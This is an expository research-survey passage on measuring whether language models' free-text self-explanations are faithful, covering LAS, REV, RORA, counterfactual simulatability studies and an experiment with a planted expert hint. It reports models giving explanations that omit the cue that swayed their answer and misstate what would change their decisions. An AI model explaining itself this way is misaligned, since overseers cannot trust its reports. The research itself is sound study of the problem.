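In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected text. A language model has access to the whole review both when it answers and when it explains, so its answer may depend on parts of the review that its explanation leaves out. Its explanation may also contain words that don't occur in the review.

Several earlier tests don't work on free-text rationales. Complement accuracy is measured on what remains of the review after the rationale is removed, but a written explanation isn't part of the review, so researchers can't remove it. "The reviewer clearly disliked the smell" would easily pass a sufficiency test, because it gives away the label. STRIPE-X requires a rationale made of selected positions in the review, and Puli and colleagues could apply it to Llama 3 only because they had asked for important words from the review. Researchers can still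 use tests that change the review and rerun the whole model, since these don't assume that any text was excluded.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. It argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs. A good explanation should make this easier, but so does one that just restates the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that tries to separate the two effects. The observer is a small language model, T5, which stands in for a person:

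1. Train the observer to predict the classifier's outputs from the input and the explanation. Randomly leave out one or the other during training, so that the observer can also work with either alone.
2. For each test example, record whether the observer predicts the output correctly from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
3. Call the example leaking if the explanation alone was enough, and non-leaking otherwise.
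4. In each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
5. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight regardless of its size.

Suppose a language model labels and explains 100 beer reviews, with these invented results:

| Group | Reviews | Correct from review alone | Correct from review and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
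| Non-leaking | 20 | 15 | 10 | −25 points |
| All | 100 | 75 | 90 | +15 points |

The raw gain is 15 points, but LAS is (25 − 25) / 2 = 0 because the explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 25 points when they gave away the label and lowered it by 25 points when they didn't.

LAS only partly adjusts for leakage. If the 20 non-leaking explanations had made no difference, LAS would still have been 12.5, even if the other 80 had only restated the label. The groups are also hard to interpret when there are only two labels. An observer that fails to predict the label from the explanation must have predicted the opposite one, and an explanation with no information about the label counts as leaking half the time by chance.

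Hase and colleagues compared human-written explanations with those from T5 models trained in four ways to answer and explain. The table shows the results on CoS-E, the multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Source of the explanation | Observer accuracy with explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One explanation per possible answer, then a choice | 88.5% | 10.3 |
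| Explanation first, then an answer | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Answer first, then an explanation of it | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Answer and explanation produced separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The model that explained an answer it had already given was the easiest to predict, but its LAS was slightly negative. Ranking by prediction accuracy alone would have put its explanations above those written by people.

Good reasons often make the answer obvious, so an explanation that leaks the label is not necessarily a bad one. The observer could guess the answer from about 85% of the human explanations on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. On e-SNLI, half of the LAS score for human explanations therefore depends on about 3% of the examples.

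When crowdworkers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) had no clear relationship with the ratings. Training a model on human approval could therefore encourage leakage.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

REV (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) is one of two later scores designed to give no credit for merely restating the label. It combines the input and the label into one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator predicts the label from this sentence alone, and another predicts it from the sentence and the explanation. REV is the difference between the log-probabilities they assign to the label. In tests on everyday questions, LAS gave high scores to explanations that were sentences like this one, while REV gave them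 low scores.

However, the restatement already contains the label, so an evaluator may have almost nothing left to learn from a good explanation. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead try to make the evaluator ignore leaks:

1. Train a small model to guess the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most.
2. Use a language model to rewrite those words once for each possible label.
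3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them.
4. Subtract the log-probability of the label given only the input from the evaluator's log-probability given the input and the explanation.

They tested the scores with planted leaks on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. A good score should rank the first two columns close together and well above the others.

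| Score | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is undefined when every explanation leaks the label, because the non-leaking group is empty. REV ranked the bare answer highest, and only RORA produced the right order. RORA also ranked the explanations of four language models in the same order as human judges.

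RORA measures how well an explanation supports the correct label, not why a model chose it. A model could guess the answer, then write down the relevant facts and score well. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) notes a related problem with its own score, which also uses correct labels. A low score can mean that the explanation was poor or that the model explained a wrong answer.

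### Predicting answers to other inputs

Another way to deal with leakage is to test the explanation on a different input, where the original answer may not apply. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it is not hard to find. Across the yes/no questions, predictions based on the explanations were right only about 80% of the time. More plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

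That figure doesn't show how well people could have predicted the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues add this baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They turned seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and asked 18 language models to classify each description and explain the answer. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed from the original in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

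The predictors saw the original answer both times, so an explanation that only restated it would add nothing. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 30%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. By topic, the gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

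Any sensible explanation of the task might have helped, so as a control the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Swapped explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
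| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than those swapped in from other models. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the swapped explanations kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from information that another model could also provide.

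The remaining advantage does not have to come from introspection. If a model associates age with heart disease, it may use age to classify a patient and then mention age when it generates a reason afterwards. Its explanation would fit its behaviour better than another model's explanation would, even without access to the original decision.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a different test. In *Would this change your answer?*, they trained two small language models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model learned from examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, from examples of the other's. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The swapped explanations in the earlier study came from models with no such training, which may be why they did slightly worse.

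Despite the average gains, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, with the explanation that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men.

How much an explanation helps also depends on its type. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well an observer could predict a model's answers to new questions about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved exact matches by only 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written before it improved them by 18 to 24. Llama 3's reasoning still gave an average gain of 18 points when the observer used it to predict other models, so again much of the gain came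 from information about the task. Naming the most important word hardly helped, but quoting the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points.

### Observers that don't need the explanation

A capable observer may predict a classifier well just by solving the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models as observers of text classifiers. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only the task description and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations improved their predictions only slightly.

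Researchers can prevent this by replacing names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", so the observer has to learn what each class means. But then an explanation can score well by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues added a baseline that explained each prediction with the name of the predicted class, and it beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such a baseline in future tests, along with extra examples of the classifier's errors.

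### Models that misjudge their own decisions

A model can also explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models do this badly. Seven language models classified people or houses using two to four features. The researchers ran the models on every combination of feature values, so they knew which changes would reverse each prediction.

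When asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house allowed, with the maximum number of rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, models usually changed too little, and they found the smallest change only 15% of the time on average. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

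This doesn't contradict the positive result from 2026, because the tests require different levels of detail. An explanation that mentions a patient's age can help an observer predict the answer for an older patient, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its answer would change. A user who needs that threshold, such as a doctor advising a patient, should not rely on the model for it.

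*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Larger models were better at editing a text so that their own prediction changed, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The edits stayed close to the original text, but the study didn't measure whether a smaller edit would have worked.

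Asking the models to name the key evidence before editing made their edits smaller and closer to the words humans had marked, but the edits changed the prediction less often. As with extracted rationales, a change that makes explanations more plausible can make them less faithful.

### Causes that the explanation leaves out

Changing the input can show that something influenced the answer, but not whether it also influenced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026) makes this argument in *What Would Falsify It?* with an experiment on multiple-choice questions. A sentence before each question claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

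When an explanation doesn't mention the expert's claim, the model may have constructed a reason from the question and answer without using the claim, or the claim may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. The text would look the same in both cases. Mentioning the expert wouldn't settle the question either, because the claim is still in the prompt and the model could refer back to it.

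Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' internal states. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, a pattern in these states almost perfectly identified the option that the expert had supposedly chosen. Removing this pattern slightly changed the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. But removing a control pattern, fitted in the same way with scrambled option labels, produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

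None of the three models passed the tests for a specific effect of the expert's claim. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the intervention had changed its internal state about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the change could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments did not establish whether the explanations draw on the expert's claim, which could still affect them through a route the tests missed.
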